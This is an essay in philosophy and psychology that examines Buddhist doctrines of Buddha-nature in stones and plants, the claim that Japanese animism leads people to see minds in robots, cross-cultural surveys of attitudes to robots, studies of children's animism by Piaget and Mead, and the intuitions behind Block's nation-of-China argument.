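A few texts do credit insentient things with something that sounds like a mental life. In an early eighth-century Chan history, the fifth patriarch, Hongren, asks whether earth, trees, tiles and stones can see forms and hear sounds. Sharf first translated this as an open question, ending in "or not?", but in his 2014 chapter he words it to expect a yes. Even then, the question is hard to take literally, because Hongren also asks whether stones can wear a robe and carry a bowl. Sharf connects the passage with the doctrine that all is mind.

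Nanyang Huizhong (675–775) went further than Hongren, teaching that walls and tiles are the mind of an old Buddha. He argued from the scriptural teaching that the whole world of ordinary existence is only mind. Since stones are in that world, he reasoned, they are mind and cannot lack Buddha-nature. When a student objected that mind and Buddha-nature are different according to scripture, Huizhong compared them to ice and water, which are the same substance in different conditions.

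The student then asked whether insentient things, if they really have mind, can preach the Dharma, the Buddha's teaching. Huizhong said that they preach magnificently and without pause. The student asked why he couldn't hear it. In the translation quoted in *Dogen's Shobogenzo, Mujo-seppo, Part 1* (2011), Huizhong said that saints could hear the preaching but that he himself could not. When the student asked how he knew about it, Huizhong replied that his deafness was convenient, because if he heard the preaching, he would be on the level of the saints and the student would be unable to hear him.

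Huizhong gave a good reply, but he didn't say how he knew that walls preach. He relied on scripture and on the premise that everything is mind, whereas Alec Keeper judged his father's stone by what he had seen it do. Huizhong held that walls preach whether or not an ordinary person hears anything, so their silence isn't evidence against his claim.

Preaching need not involve experience either. The *Treatise on No Mind*, another Chan text of the period, mentions a celestial drum that has no mind but spontaneously gives out teachings. Huizhong may have thought of walls similarly, though he did not correct the student's suggestion that they have mind.

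Huizhong's answer to another question suggests that he did not think of each wall as a separate subject. The student complained that no scripture records an insentient thing becoming a Buddha. Huizhong asked whether a prince who becomes king has to receive each territory separately. The prince does not, and Huizhong argued that in the same way, all lands belong to the body of the cosmic Buddha Vairocana when sentient beings receive the prophecy of their Buddhahood. A territory belongs to the king without becoming a king itself, and by the same reasoning a wall can share in the Buddha's awakening without having an awakening, or an experience, of its own.

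### Grasses, trees and Dōgen in Japan

Sharf lists the founders of Japan's Shingon, Tendai, Sōtō and Nichiren schools among those who accepted the doctrine. Japanese Buddhists spoke of *sōmoku jōbutsu*, the attainment of Buddhahood by grasses and trees. The phrase alone doesn't tell us whether a Japanese author who used it thought that plants feel, because Jizang had already said that grass and trees attain Buddhahood together with sentient beings while denying that they have minds. Chen (2014), in *Buddha-Nature of Insentient Beings*, describes the doctrine as a meditation technique in which people learn to see themselves and the outside world as identical. A meditator can do this without believing that trees are conscious.

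Dōgen (1200–1253), who founded the Sōtō school, devoted an essay to Huizhong's claim that the insentient preach. He seems to have used "insentient" in an unusual sense. According to the translator's introduction to Dōgen's *On the Dharma That Nonsentient Beings Express*, the word refers to whatever exists just as it is, including trees and stones but also people who have freed themselves from greed, hatred and delusion. Nishijima, in his commentary on *shinji shobogenzo book 2 case 48*, likewise says that Dōgen's term covers human beings as well as mountains and rivers. A person who has overcome greed still sees and hears, so when Dōgen calls something insentient, he isn't necessarily denying that it has experiences. Nor is he necessarily claiming that stones have experiences when he says that the insentient preach.

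Another of his essays comes closer to attributing a mind to plants. In Waddell and Abe's translation, *Shobogenzo Buddha-nature*, Dōgen says that Buddhists call all things possessed of mind sentient beings, and that grass and trees are sentient beings too because they are themselves mind. He was probably denying any separation between grass and mind, since he says that grass *is* mind, as Huizhong had said of walls, rather than that each blade *has* a mind. His wording does not exclude the stronger claim that a blade of grass is aware.

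### Disagreement within one tradition

None of these authors says plainly that a stone has experiences of its own. Hongren's question and Dōgen's remark about grass come closest, and Zhanran comes close to them on Chen's interpretation. Jizang and the *Treatise on Severing Discernment* say that plants have no minds. Accepting the doctrine therefore did not always mean attributing consciousness to stones.

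The monks who rejected the idea that insentient things have Buddha-nature could still conceive of it. Huihai, for example, worked out what it would imply about dead donkeys. Sharf suggests that these doctrines served as thought experiments about death, the self and awakening, much as brain transplants do in modern philosophy. If he is right, even some supporters may have been exploring an idea rather than stating what they believed about actual objects.

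The two sides came from the same culture. Zhanran and Guanding belonged to the same school, and Shenhui and Huizhong were contemporaries within Chan. Sharf thinks that Shenhui's followers used the issue to set themselves apart from a competing branch of Chan, and the two branches' records put Hongren on opposite sides. By the Song dynasty, which began in 960, the doctrine that insentient things have Buddha-nature had gained wide acceptance in the Tiantai and Chan schools. The dispute continues, and two recent Japanese scholars, Matsumoto Shirō and Hakamaya Noriaki, reject the whole idea of Buddha-nature as contrary to the Buddha's original teaching. Anyone who cites Buddhism to explain why Japanese people might accept conscious robots therefore needs to specify which Buddhists they mean.

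## The claim that Japanese people readily see minds in robots

Writers on robotics have often cited Buddhism and Shinto to explain why robots are so prominent in Japan. They argue that these traditions make it natural to see spirits in man-made objects, so Japanese people accept robots as beings with minds more readily than Westerners do. Western journalists have also claimed that the Japanese love robots. Researchers have tested the journalists' claim several times and found little support for it, but they have tested the claim about minds much less.

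### From spirits in trees to spirits in robots

*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) sets out the religious argument. Shinto, the original religion of Japan, derives from the belief that spirits can inhabit objects, and the paper suggests that if a tree or a stone can have a spirit, a robot could too. Judaism, Christianity and Islam, however, forbid idols, and someone who builds a humanlike machine may seem to be usurping God's role. An Arab journalist once called the creation of robots a "God-crushing act". By contrast, the Japanese robot pioneer Makoto Nishimura wrote in 1928 that if humans are nature's children, artificial humans are its grandchildren. Naho Kitano has also connected Japanese animism with robots, as have Jensen and Blok, who call the connection "techno-animism".

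*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) reports a Buddhist version of the argument, in which Christianity strictly separates things that have souls from things that don't, whereas in Buddhism spirits may live in every object. This oversimplifies Buddhism, because even the monks who said stones have Buddha-nature did not usually mean that spirits lived in them.

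Defenders of the claim also cite the roboticist Masahiro Mori, best known for the "uncanny valley", his 1970 proposal that robots start to seem eerie when they become very humanlike. According to MacDorman and colleagues, Mori proposed in 1982 that robots, like people, could bring their workings into alignment and so realise their Buddha-nature. He may have meant that a robot could have a mind, or he may have thought of robots as Jizang thought of grass and trees, which in Jizang's view attain Buddhahood without one. Either way, this was one engineer's proposal, and most Japanese people may never have thought about it.

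Ceremonies for objects are better evidence of what ordinary people do. *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* (Takahashi, Ban and Asada, 2016) says that some Japanese people believe dolls, scissors and other things develop minds after long use. These people often hold a memorial ceremony before disposing of the objects. At least one Buddhist temple has also held funerals for Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

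However, people can hold a ceremony for a doll or robot for reasons other than believing it has a mind. A woman may take her old dolls to a temple because she is grateful to them, because they remind her of her childhood, or because putting them in the rubbish feels wrong. The owner of a broken Aibo may want to mark the end of a period of his life. We would have to ask them whether they think the doll or robot ever felt anything.

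Takahashi and colleagues also say that the idea of inanimate objects having minds is "hard to make sense of" in traditional Christian culture, which regards the mind as a special gift from God. They support this claim about what people can conceive only with a remark about Christian doctrine. A Christian who believes that God gives minds only to certain creatures can still understand the idea of a doll having one. Popular fiction also counts against a sharp contrast between the two cultures. Astro Boy, the hero of a Japanese comic that ran from 1951 to 1981, is a robot with human emotions. American audiences could just as easily follow *Bicentennial Man*, a film about a robot that wants to be human.

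### What Japanese roboticists said about Shinto

MacDorman and colleagues note that few Japanese people today believe in the literal truth of Shinto or Buddhism. They think the two religions affected attitudes to technology less directly, as part of the background to Japan's modernisation. For example, neither religion resisted science as some Western believers did. This is reasonable, but it is about accepting technology, and a country can welcome robots in its factories without anyone thinking that the robots have minds.

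In earlier interviews, Japanese robotics researchers often cited Shinto animism as a reason Japan accepts robots, but none said they believed in animism themselves. They were explaining what other Japanese people think, and those people might also have attributed the belief to others rather than to themselves.

The researchers' position on whether a robot could be conscious seemed closer to functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, so that any material with the right organisation could have them. MacDorman and colleagues compare it to the positions of the American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Daniel Dennett. A Japanese functionalist can therefore think a conscious robot is possible for the same reasons as an American one, without believing in spirits.

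### Liking, ceremony, spirit and feeling

The claim that Japanese people "accept" robots can mean at least four things. They might like robots, treat them with ceremony, believe that robots have spirits, or think that robots feel, and only the last of these attributes consciousness to robots.

Any of these attitudes can occur without the others. Someone may be very fond of her robot vacuum cleaner while being certain it feels nothing. A priest may conduct a funeral for an Aibo because its owner asked him to. The Cree artist Archer Pechawis thinks many objects have spirits without being conscious, and a Japanese person could think the same of a robot. Someone who became convinced that robots feel might like them less, because she would worry about switching them off.

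Most of the surveys that people cite in this debate are about liking.

### Surveys of attitudes to robots

Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005), in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, gave a questionnaire to 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands. Most of them were students. The Japanese participants were significantly more concerned than the others about how robots might affect society.

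The 2007 study used the same questionnaire, the Negative Attitude towards Robots Scale, with 467 people from seven countries. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with fourteen statements about talking to and working with robots, the influence of robots on society, and robots that have emotions. About half of the participants came from universities and the rest from online communities for Aibo fans. The table shows the average scores, where higher scores mean more negative attitudes.

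| Country | Participants | Interaction | Social influence | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese do not love robots as much as people assume, and that they worry about robots' impact on society and particularly about the emotional side of interacting with them. The averages support only part of this conclusion. Of the seven groups, Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots, and the Japanese were the most negative about robots with emotions. But the Japanese average for concern about robots' social influence was the third lowest, and significantly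 lower than the German average.

Even the differences in the table call for some caution. Aibo fans, who were more positive than other participants, made up 60% of the Japanese sample but only 38% of the German one. On emotion, the Japanese differed significantly only from the Germans, and that difference was barely significant. Another table in the paper, which splits the averages by country and Aibo community membership, is inconsistent with this one.

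The more important problem is that people can have a negative attitude toward robots and still see minds in them. One of the statements about emotion is "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions". Participants can answer it by supposing that a robot has emotions, without believing that any robot does. A participant who thinks robots with emotions are likely to appear soon may be more uneasy than someone who has never taken the idea seriously. The Japanese scores are therefore evidence against the stereotype that Japanese people love robots, but not evidence that Japanese people deny minds to robots.

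Only the 230 Aibo fans were asked what robots reminded them of. Across all seven countries, 188 chose machines, 25 chose animals and 17 chose humans. These figures suggest that even people who spend their free time discussing a robot dog mostly think of robots as machines, though someone who is reminded of a machine may still think a robot has feelings.

MacDorman and colleagues compared 479 academics at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University. Most of the useful comparisons are between men, because men made up 95% of the Osaka participants but only 52% of the Indiana participants. Both groups preferred people to robots. On a scale from −3 (a strong preference for people) to +3 (a strong preference for robots), the Japanese men averaged −1.76 and the American men −2.23. On a scale from −5 (very cold) to +5 (very warm), the Japanese men rated their feelings towards robots at 0.94 and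 the American men at 0.42. These differences are statistically significant but small, and the researchers say they hardly indicate a "robot mania".

People may give the answers they think are expected of them, particularly if they regard their own country as friendly to robots. The researchers therefore added an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort things into categories. In one part, participants press one key for robots and pleasant words and another for humans and unpleasant words. In another part, the pairings are reversed. Participants who are faster when humans share a key with pleasant words probably associate pleasantness more strongly with humans than with robots. The Japanese and American men had the same average score, and both groups associated pleasant words more with humans. In a second test, both groups associated weapons more with robots than with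 humans, and the association was stronger among the Americans.

Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, found a similar pattern in two experiments with 669 Japanese and Dutch participants in total. The Japanese participants reported more positive attitudes to robots, but there was no evidence of a difference on the implicit test. Japanese people do seem to say slightly warmer things about robots than some Westerners do. However, an implicit test doesn't reveal what people really believe, because a person can pick up an association from films or the news without agreeing with it.

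A less expected result from Indiana and Osaka was that academics who knew nothing about robots felt warmer towards them (1.53) than those with some familiarity (0.45). MacDorman and colleagues suggest that the first group was imagining characters from popular culture, while some of the second group was imagining laboratory equipment. The Osaka academics had far more contact with robots, from reading about them to building them. If they were also more likely to imagine laboratory equipment, the survey was partly comparing attitudes to different things.

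### Economic reasons for having robots

If Japanese people don't like robots much more than Americans do, something else must explain why Japan has so many. MacDorman and colleagues offer mainly economic explanations. By 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States. Japanese companies that introduced robots tended to retrain workers instead of dismissing them, so workers had less reason to object. The government also hoped robots would help care for an ageing population, and some planners preferred this to bringing in many foreign healthcare workers. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has likewise emphasised how the state and industry promoted robots.

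The researchers also report Sara Kiesler's suggestion that the growth of robotics in Japan sustains itself. Once Japan had trained many robot engineers for its factories, those engineers had an interest in finding new uses for their skills. They may have created a market for robot pets, as American lawyers have created a demand for lawsuits.

These explanations make the number of robots in Japan weaker evidence that Japanese people see minds in them, since a factory manager buys a welding robot because it welds well. But the explanations don't show that Japanese people lack such beliefs. A government could promote care robots for economic reasons, and the people who live with them could still come to think that the robots have feelings.

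### Japanese ratings of robots' mental capacities

Takahashi and colleagues asked about minds more directly. They gave 500 Japanese people aged 17 to 75 a version of Gray and colleagues' questionnaire on eighteen mental capacities. Participants rated an adult friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god. As in the original study, two dimensions accounted for most of the differences, and the researchers identified them with experience and agency.

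The robot and the supercomputer scored higher on agency than the adult friend, whereas the robot in the study by Gray and colleagues had scored lower than adult humans. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that Japanese people may attribute more agency to artificial things than Westerners do, and connect this with animism.

Higher ratings for agency would not show that Japanese people think robots feel. The agency scores are also hard to interpret because of how Takahashi and colleagues calculated them. In their analysis, the ability to plan raises the score (with a weight of .59), but the ability to feel hunger (−.57), pain (−.52) or fear (−.49) lowers it. A supercomputer's agency score therefore goes up when participants say that it can't feel hunger or pain. In the original study, the weights for hunger and pain were positive. The high scores of the robot and the supercomputer in Japan may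 thus partly reflect a belief that they lack feelings. The two studies also used different robots and rating scales, and Takahashi and colleagues had no Western participants.

They point out, though, that if someone has a strong impression that a humanlike android is hungry but answers from her knowledge that it can't be, the questionnaire will miss the impression. So they also asked participants to rate each character between pairs of adjectives such as "cold" and "warm" or "unemotional" and "emotional". The two main dimensions from these ratings correlated strongly with experience and agency. The ratings may capture impressions better, but they are a less direct measure of whether someone believes that a robot feels.

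### Animism and judgments about the iCub robot

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) made the most detailed attempt to connect animism with judgments about robots, in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*. Their model has three levels. The first is animism, a cultural belief. The second is a set of three tendencies that vary between individuals: explaining a robot's behaviour by mental states (mentalising), crediting it with a spirit (spiritualising) and classing it as close to human (humanising). The third is the attribution of intention, cognition and emotion to the robot. They expected animism to affect these attributions only through the three tendencies. For example, a believer in mountain spirits might be readier to think that a robot has a spirit, and therefore readier to think that it has emotions.

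The researchers measured animism with two items from a scale in Ikeuchi's 2010 paper on memorial services for dolls. One item is about accepting that spirits live in the sea and in mountains. The researchers changed the original word "God" to "Spirit" to suit people from traditions with many gods or none. The item doesn't mention man-made objects, and someone could accept that a spirit lives *in* the sea without thinking that the sea itself is conscious.

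Participants then looked at thirteen picture stories about iCub, a childlike humanoid robot. For each story, they rated how well two sentences described it, a mechanical one such as "iCub is scanning the environment" and a mental one such as "iCub is interested in these objects". A participant's mentalising score was the difference between the two ratings. To measure humanising, the researchers had participants move a slider between the outlines of a robot and a human. To measure spiritualising, they asked participants to what extent the robot had a spirit or was conscious. Finally, participants completed a separate questionnaire on the robot's intentions, thinking and emotions.

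Experiment 1 had 270 online participants in 27 countries. The largest groups were from Peru (44), the United Arab Emirates (40) and Paraguay (34), and only two people were from Japan. The researchers analysed the answers with a path model, a set of regressions estimated together. Each path shows how well one measure predicts another when the other measures are held constant.

People with stronger animist beliefs scored higher on spiritualising and humanising, but not on mentalising. Spiritualising predicted attributions of cognition and emotion, and humanising predicted all three attributions. Contrary to what the researchers expected, animism also predicted attributions of cognition and emotion directly. This is some evidence that animists more readily attribute feelings to a robot, but only two participants were Japanese, so we can't draw conclusions about Japan from it.

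Experiment 2 compared 153 East Asian participants (99 Koreans and 54 Japanese) with 160 Western participants (81 Germans and 79 Americans). The East Asian group reported slightly more animism, but group membership accounted for only about 1% of the variation. This is weak support for the idea that animism explains a large difference between Japanese and Western views of robots.

The results for the whole sample also differed from those of Experiment 1. Spiritualising no longer predicted cognition or emotion, while mentalising now predicted emotion and animism now predicted mentalising. The researchers think this may be because mentalising and spiritualising were so closely related in the second sample, where their correlation, after controlling for other variables, was .73, compared with .26 in the first experiment. When two measures overlap that much, it is hard to separate their effects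 in a regression.

Spatola and colleagues then fitted the model separately to the two groups. Stronger animist beliefs were associated with humanising the robot in the Western group and with mentalising in the East Asian group. The table shows how much of the variation in each tendency the model accounted for.

| Tendency | Western group | East Asian group |
|---|---|---|
| Humanising | 12.9% | 0.2% |
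| Mentalising | 3.5% | 11.9% |

So Americans who accept that there are spirits in the mountains are somewhat more likely than other Americans to move the slider towards the human outline, while Koreans who accept it are somewhat more likely than other Koreans to say that iCub is interested in the objects. The researchers conclude that Westerners may take the question "Does this robot have a mind?" to be about how similar the robot is to a human, while East Asians may take it to be about whether it can think and have emotions.

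This would matter a great deal for comparisons between countries, because two people could give the same rating and mean different things by it. But the evidence is still weak. The researchers report no direct test of whether the paths in the two groups differ, and a path can be significant in one group and not the other by chance. Almost two thirds of the East Asian group were Korean, so we can learn little from the result about Shinto, a Japanese religion. And since everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, the model can't show that animism causes the other attitudes.

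Another problem with the spiritualising item is that it combines "spirit" and "conscious" in a single rating. The researchers justify this by saying that "soul" or "spirit" may indicate a conscious subject. But someone who thinks iCub has a spirit but feels nothing could give it a high rating, and so could a functionalist who thinks iCub is conscious but doesn't believe in spirits. When animism predicts a high rating, we can't tell whether animists are attributing a spirit, consciousness or both to the robot. The item may also have overlapped with mentalising in Experiment 2 because many participants responded mainly to the word "conscious".

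The emotion ratings are a better measure of whether participants thought the robot had experiences. Spatola and colleagues collected these ratings from both groups but reported only how the ratings related to the other measures, not whether the East Asian participants gave higher ones.

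## Comparative studies of minds in objects, robots and organisations

Spatola and colleagues compared adults, who had already learned whatever their societies teach about spirits and machines. The differences between adults might arise because children everywhere start by seeing minds in objects and some societies train them out of it, or because children start without this tendency and some societies teach it to them. Psychologists and anthropologists were already arguing about this in the 1920s.

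### Piaget's theory of children's animism

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that all young children pass through a stage in which they regard objects as living things with a will of their own. He based this on long individual interviews with Swiss children, in which he followed up on each answer. On his account, a child first takes anything active to be conscious, then only things that move, then only things that move by themselves, and finally only animals. Piaget also thought that young children reasoned more like the people his contemporaries called "primitive" than like educated Western adults.

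If animism results from an immature mind, it should appear in the children of every society and be especially easy to find where the adults believe in spirits and nobody goes to school. The American anthropologist Margaret Mead looked for it in such a society.

### Mead's tests in Manus

Mead worked from December 1928 to June 1929 in Pere, a village of 210 people in a lagoon off the island of Manus, now part of Papua New Guinea. She published her results in 1932, and Dubovskaya and Mescheryakov (2013) retell them in detail in *Феномен детского анимизма в исследованиях Маргарет Мид*. She studied 41 children, 22 aged about two to six and 19 aged about six to twelve. After a month she had learned enough of the Manus language to question them.

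For five months she took notes on what the children said and did in their families, in canoes and at play. She collected about 32,000 of their drawings, though none of them had used a pencil before she came. She showed them ink blots and asked what each one looked like. She also set up six situations that she thought might prompt a child to give an animistic explanation.

| What Mead did | Typical response |
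|---|---|
| Suggested that a canoe was bad because it had drifted away | Someone hadn't fastened it properly |
| Hung up glass wind chimes and compared them to a local magic charm | The wind moves the paper, the paper shakes the strings, and the pieces of glass hit each other |
| Made a paper doll dance by pulling a string | Younger children copied the dance; older ones wanted to pull the string |
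| Suggested that the pencil was to blame when a child disliked his or her own drawing | The child took the blame |
| Asked how a typewriter put writing on the page | Children from about five or six worked out most of the mechanism |
| Dropped Japanese paper flowers into water, where they opened | Water gets in and makes the flower bigger, or loosens the twisted paper |

Mead was interested only in what she called spontaneous animism. She would have counted a drawing of a steamship with a face, but not an English-speaking child calling a ship "she", because the child is following a convention of English. Hallowell similarly refused to infer beliefs about stones from Ojibwe plurals. When a Manus child reported that one spirit had married another the night before, Mead took the child to be repeating adult gossip.

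By this standard she didn't find a single case. The adults were very different. If a stone fell in the bushes near a man, he would usually mutter that it was a spirit. In almost every house the skull of a dead relative hung from the rafters, and the man of the house asked the relative's spirit for advice, sometimes by piercing a betel leaf and watching which way the juice ran. The children saw all this and took little interest. Most boys with a guardian spirit knew its name, but only one had ever talked to his, and the other children thought he was not quite normal. Only about half a dozen of the drawings showed spirits. When a drawing of a person went wrong, the children labelled it a *tchinal*, a kind of land devil that adults frightened them with.

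The children sometimes ignored adult beliefs, even ones about their own safety. Adults thought that a person whose reflection fell on fresh water left part of his soul there, in the power of a demon. They were wary of taking children to the mainland because the children liked to lean over the side of the canoe and watch their faces change in the water.

Mead concluded that immaturity alone can't explain animism, since Manus children were less animistic than their parents. She looked to their upbringing for an explanation. Their language had few metaphors and used a single pronoun for "he", "she" and "it". From the age of two or three they had to learn how water, fire and canoes behave, and adults punished them for clumsiness. Adults told them no stories and taught them about religion only around puberty or later. Western parents, by contrast, introduced small children to fairy tales and talking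 animals, and schools later taught the children not to believe in them.

This explanation fits her observations, but she could not test it in one village, and she admitted that her study supported only a negative conclusion. She left open whether every human mind has a tendency towards animism, which upbringing can encourage or suppress, or whether only some people have it and everyone else learns their ideas through language and religion.

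### Criticism of Mead's result

The many follow-up studies inspired by Piaget generally did not support Mead's findings, according to a handbook of cross-cultural psychology quoted by Dubovskaya and Mescheryakov. Early ones include Wayne Dennis's work with Zuni and Hopi children, published in 1943, and Gustav Jahoda's with Ga, Ewe and Fante children in Ghana. But the studies didn't settle the matter in Piaget's favour either. Jahoda's survey of the research, *Child Animism* (1958), covers a study of 98 Hopi and written tests of several hundred schoolchildren in Birmingham, England. It describes the status of the whole concept as somewhat uncertain.

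One difficulty is that Mead and Piaget asked different questions. Mead did not try to reproduce Piaget's interviews, and none of her six situations involved asking whether an object was alive or could feel. When she suggested that a canoe that had drifted away was bad, the children replied that someone had tied it up carelessly. Their answer doesn't show whether they thought the canoe was conscious, because they could have explained a horse wandering off in the same way.

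Mead's notes on dogs show how much her method could miss. The Manus did not name their dogs or talk about them, so Mead decided to count it as animism if a child spoke to a dog or commented on its feelings. No child did. Yet the children watched adults kick dogs every day, and they probably thought the dogs felt something. If so, they thought it without mentioning it, and their silence about the feelings of canoes is also weak evidence that they thought canoes had none.

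Piaget's method may have erred in the other direction. When an adult asks whether the sun knows where it is going, a child may assume that the question is reasonable and invent an answer. *What Preschoolers Know About Animate and Inanimate Objects* questions whether interviews can reveal what very young children know, and investigates why Piaget's tasks produced animistic answers. It describes other experiments in which young children distinguished animate from inanimate things much as adults do. Four-year-olds said that animals have brains and that other things don't. Children tended to say that worms have hearts but twigs do not, although the two look alike.

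In another of these experiments, children judged that "the lady is sorry" was a sensible sentence and "the door is sorry" was not. Asking whether an idea makes sense comes closer to testing conceivability than most questions in this literature do. But a child may call a sentence silly because it is obviously false, and a child who enjoys a cartoon about a sorry door seems to have no trouble imagining one.

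Mead's study is still good evidence that children can grow up among adults who talk about spirits all day without talking that way themselves. A visitor who heard only the adults of Pere would have got a misleading impression of the village. Mead didn't ask whether the children attributed experiences to anything.

### How Weisman and colleagues recovered concepts from answers

In a more recent study, published in 2021, the psychologist Kara Weisman and colleagues did ask about feelings directly. They asked 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu simple questions, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. The subjects of the questions included a rock, a cell phone, a beetle, a child and a ghost, according to a summary by UMass Amherst, the university of one of the researchers.

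The study was part of a larger project on minds and spiritual experience. In *What anthropologists can learn from psychologists, and the other way around*, Weisman and Luhrmann (2020) recall heated arguments before the fieldwork about whether anyone could compare how people in different places think about minds when it wasn't clear what a "mind" was. The short questions avoid this problem because nobody has to translate the word "mind". The researchers ask about hunger, memory and love separately, then use factor analysis to find which of them people treat as belonging together.

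Suppose someone answers four questions about four things, and we write 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| | Gets hungry | Feels pain | Remembers | Thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beetle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the answer about hunger matches the answer about pain, so the correlation between them is 1. The same is true of remembering and thinking. But knowing whether something gets hungry doesn't help us predict whether it remembers. One of the two things that get hungry remembers, and so does one of the two that don't, so the correlation between hunger and memory is 0.

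Factor analysis explains such correlations by supposing that a few hidden variables, called factors, lie behind the many answers. With two factors, the model for the answer to question *j* is

answer*ⱼ* = *a*ⱼ*F*₁ + *b*ⱼ*F*₂ + error*ⱼ*

The weights *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ, called loadings, show how closely a capacity follows each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated and all variables are standardised, the model predicts that the correlation between questions *j* and *k* is *a*ⱼ*a*ₖ + *b*ⱼ*b*ₖ. In the example, hunger and pain have loadings of 1 on the first factor and 0 on the second, and memory and thinking have the reverse. The formula then gives exactly the correlations in the table. We might call the first factor "body" and the second "mind", but those names would be our interpretation.

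Real answers are much messier, so researchers have to choose how many factors to keep. The loadings also fall between the extremes, as they do in Gray and colleagues' table for experience and agency, which came from a closely related method.

### The same division in five countries, except for emotions

Among both adults and children in all five countries, cognitive abilities such as memory and thought formed one group, and bodily sensations such as hunger and pain formed another. The researchers suggest that some distinction between mind and body is common across very different cultures and that children have it by middle childhood.

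Social and emotional capacities, such as feeling love or guilt, went with the body, went with the mind or formed a third group, depending on the site and on whether the respondents were adults or children. Adults in Ghana and Vanuatu grouped emotions with perception and thought. Children were most like the adults around them in how they separated mind from body and least like them in where they placed emotions. The researchers infer that children may be predisposed to separate thinking from bodily experience but have to learn from their society how much to value each part of mental life. In Ghana, for example, they found that ideas about the mind reflected a need to protect private thoughts from malevolent people, and in Vanuatu a need for social harmony.

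The difference over emotions may be smaller than it looks. A commentary on the study, excerpted in Ethical Psychology (2021), points out that the analysis did not include social and moral capacities. Without that contrast, emotion and cognition may have seemed similar enough to merge in Ghana and Vanuatu, and the two might separate there as well if researchers added such capacities. A factor analysis can only group the capacities that researchers ask about, so different questions could produce different groups from the same people.

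People's habits of answering can also affect the groups. Elsewhere in the project, participants in Ghana tended to say yes to more questions about hearing God's voice than those at other sites. Weisman and Luhrmann report that the team had to ask whether such findings were informative or resulted from how the questions were put. If everyone at one site rated everything slightly higher, the correlations there would not change. But if only some people said yes to nearly every question, all the correlations would rise, and groups that were really distinct would be harder to tell apart. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, a later paper by Weisman and others, offers some reassurance, as it found very similar factors in the United States among people recruited online and people approached in public places.

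### Why the same concepts can go with different beliefs about rocks

People in the five countries share a division between mind and body, but they may still disagree about which things have minds. In the made-up example, the phone remembers and thinks and the rock does neither. A second respondent could say that the rock remembers and thinks and the phone does neither. Her answers would swap the last two rows of the table but leave every correlation unchanged, so a factor analysis would recover the same two factors with the same loadings.

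To find out whether Ghanaians attribute more mental capacity to a rock than Americans do, we would have to compare the two groups' answers about rocks. Factor analysis leaves out the differences between those answers and shows which capacities go together. So the result isn't evidence for or against the claim that some societies see minds in stones more readily than others.

People everywhere seem to distinguish capacities like memory from capacities like hunger, but neither group corresponds to consciousness. Pain and hunger are experiences, but so are sadness and the look of a page, which people may group with thinking. Remembering need not involve experience at all. Someone who says that her phone remembers things may only mean that it stores phone numbers.

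The variation in how people classify emotions could affect what they believe about machines. Suppose one person groups love with thought, and another groups it with hunger and pain. If both become convinced that a robot can think, the first may find it easier to believe that it can love. The researchers suggest that different views of emotion could affect whether people fear or embrace artificial intelligence. This is a reasonable guess, but a pattern across beetles, ghosts and children need not extend to robots, and someone who groups love with thought may still deny both to every machine.

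### Block's nation of China

People also describe companies and countries in mental terms, as when a newspaper reports that a bank regrets its mistakes or that a nation is in mourning. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian (2010), in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, asked whether Americans and people in Hong Kong take such descriptions equally seriously. They wanted to weaken the philosopher Ned Block's well-known 1978 argument against functionalism.

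Functionalism puts no limit on what a mind can be made of, so Block imagined one made of people. In his thought experiment, each citizen of China gets a radio and simple instructions about whom to call when they receive certain calls, so that each does the job of one element in a human mind. Together the citizens control an artificial body. While they do this, the nation has the functional organisation of a single person.

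A functionalist seems forced to say that the nation of China then has a mind of its own, with its own pains and pleasures. Block and many others found this absurd, because they thought it obvious that there is nothing it is like to be China. They concluded that functionalism must be wrong or at least incomplete.

Block's argument depends on our confidence that the nation feels nothing. He does not derive this from a theory of consciousness, and those who agree with him often appeal to common sense. Huebner and colleagues accept that most philosophers and students would share Block's intuition. They note that philosophers discuss what it is like to be a bat, whereas the question "What is it like to be Microsoft?" sounds confused. But they suspect the intuition might be less universal than philosophers assume.

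### American and Hong Kong judgements about groups

The experiment built on earlier work by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, who asked people to rate sentences about the mental states of a fictional Acme Corporation on a seven-point scale from "sounds weird" to "sounds natural". Their participants were unwilling to attribute feelings, or other mental states that philosophers regard as conscious, to the company.

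Huebner and colleagues compared how people in the United States and Hong Kong judge individuals and groups. The Hong Kong participants were students on English-language courses at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who answered in English. In both places people were more willing to attribute conscious states to individuals than to groups, but the difference was smaller in Hong Kong. According to the paper's abstract on PhilArchive, this shows that the intuition that groups aren't conscious is "to some extent, culturally specific".

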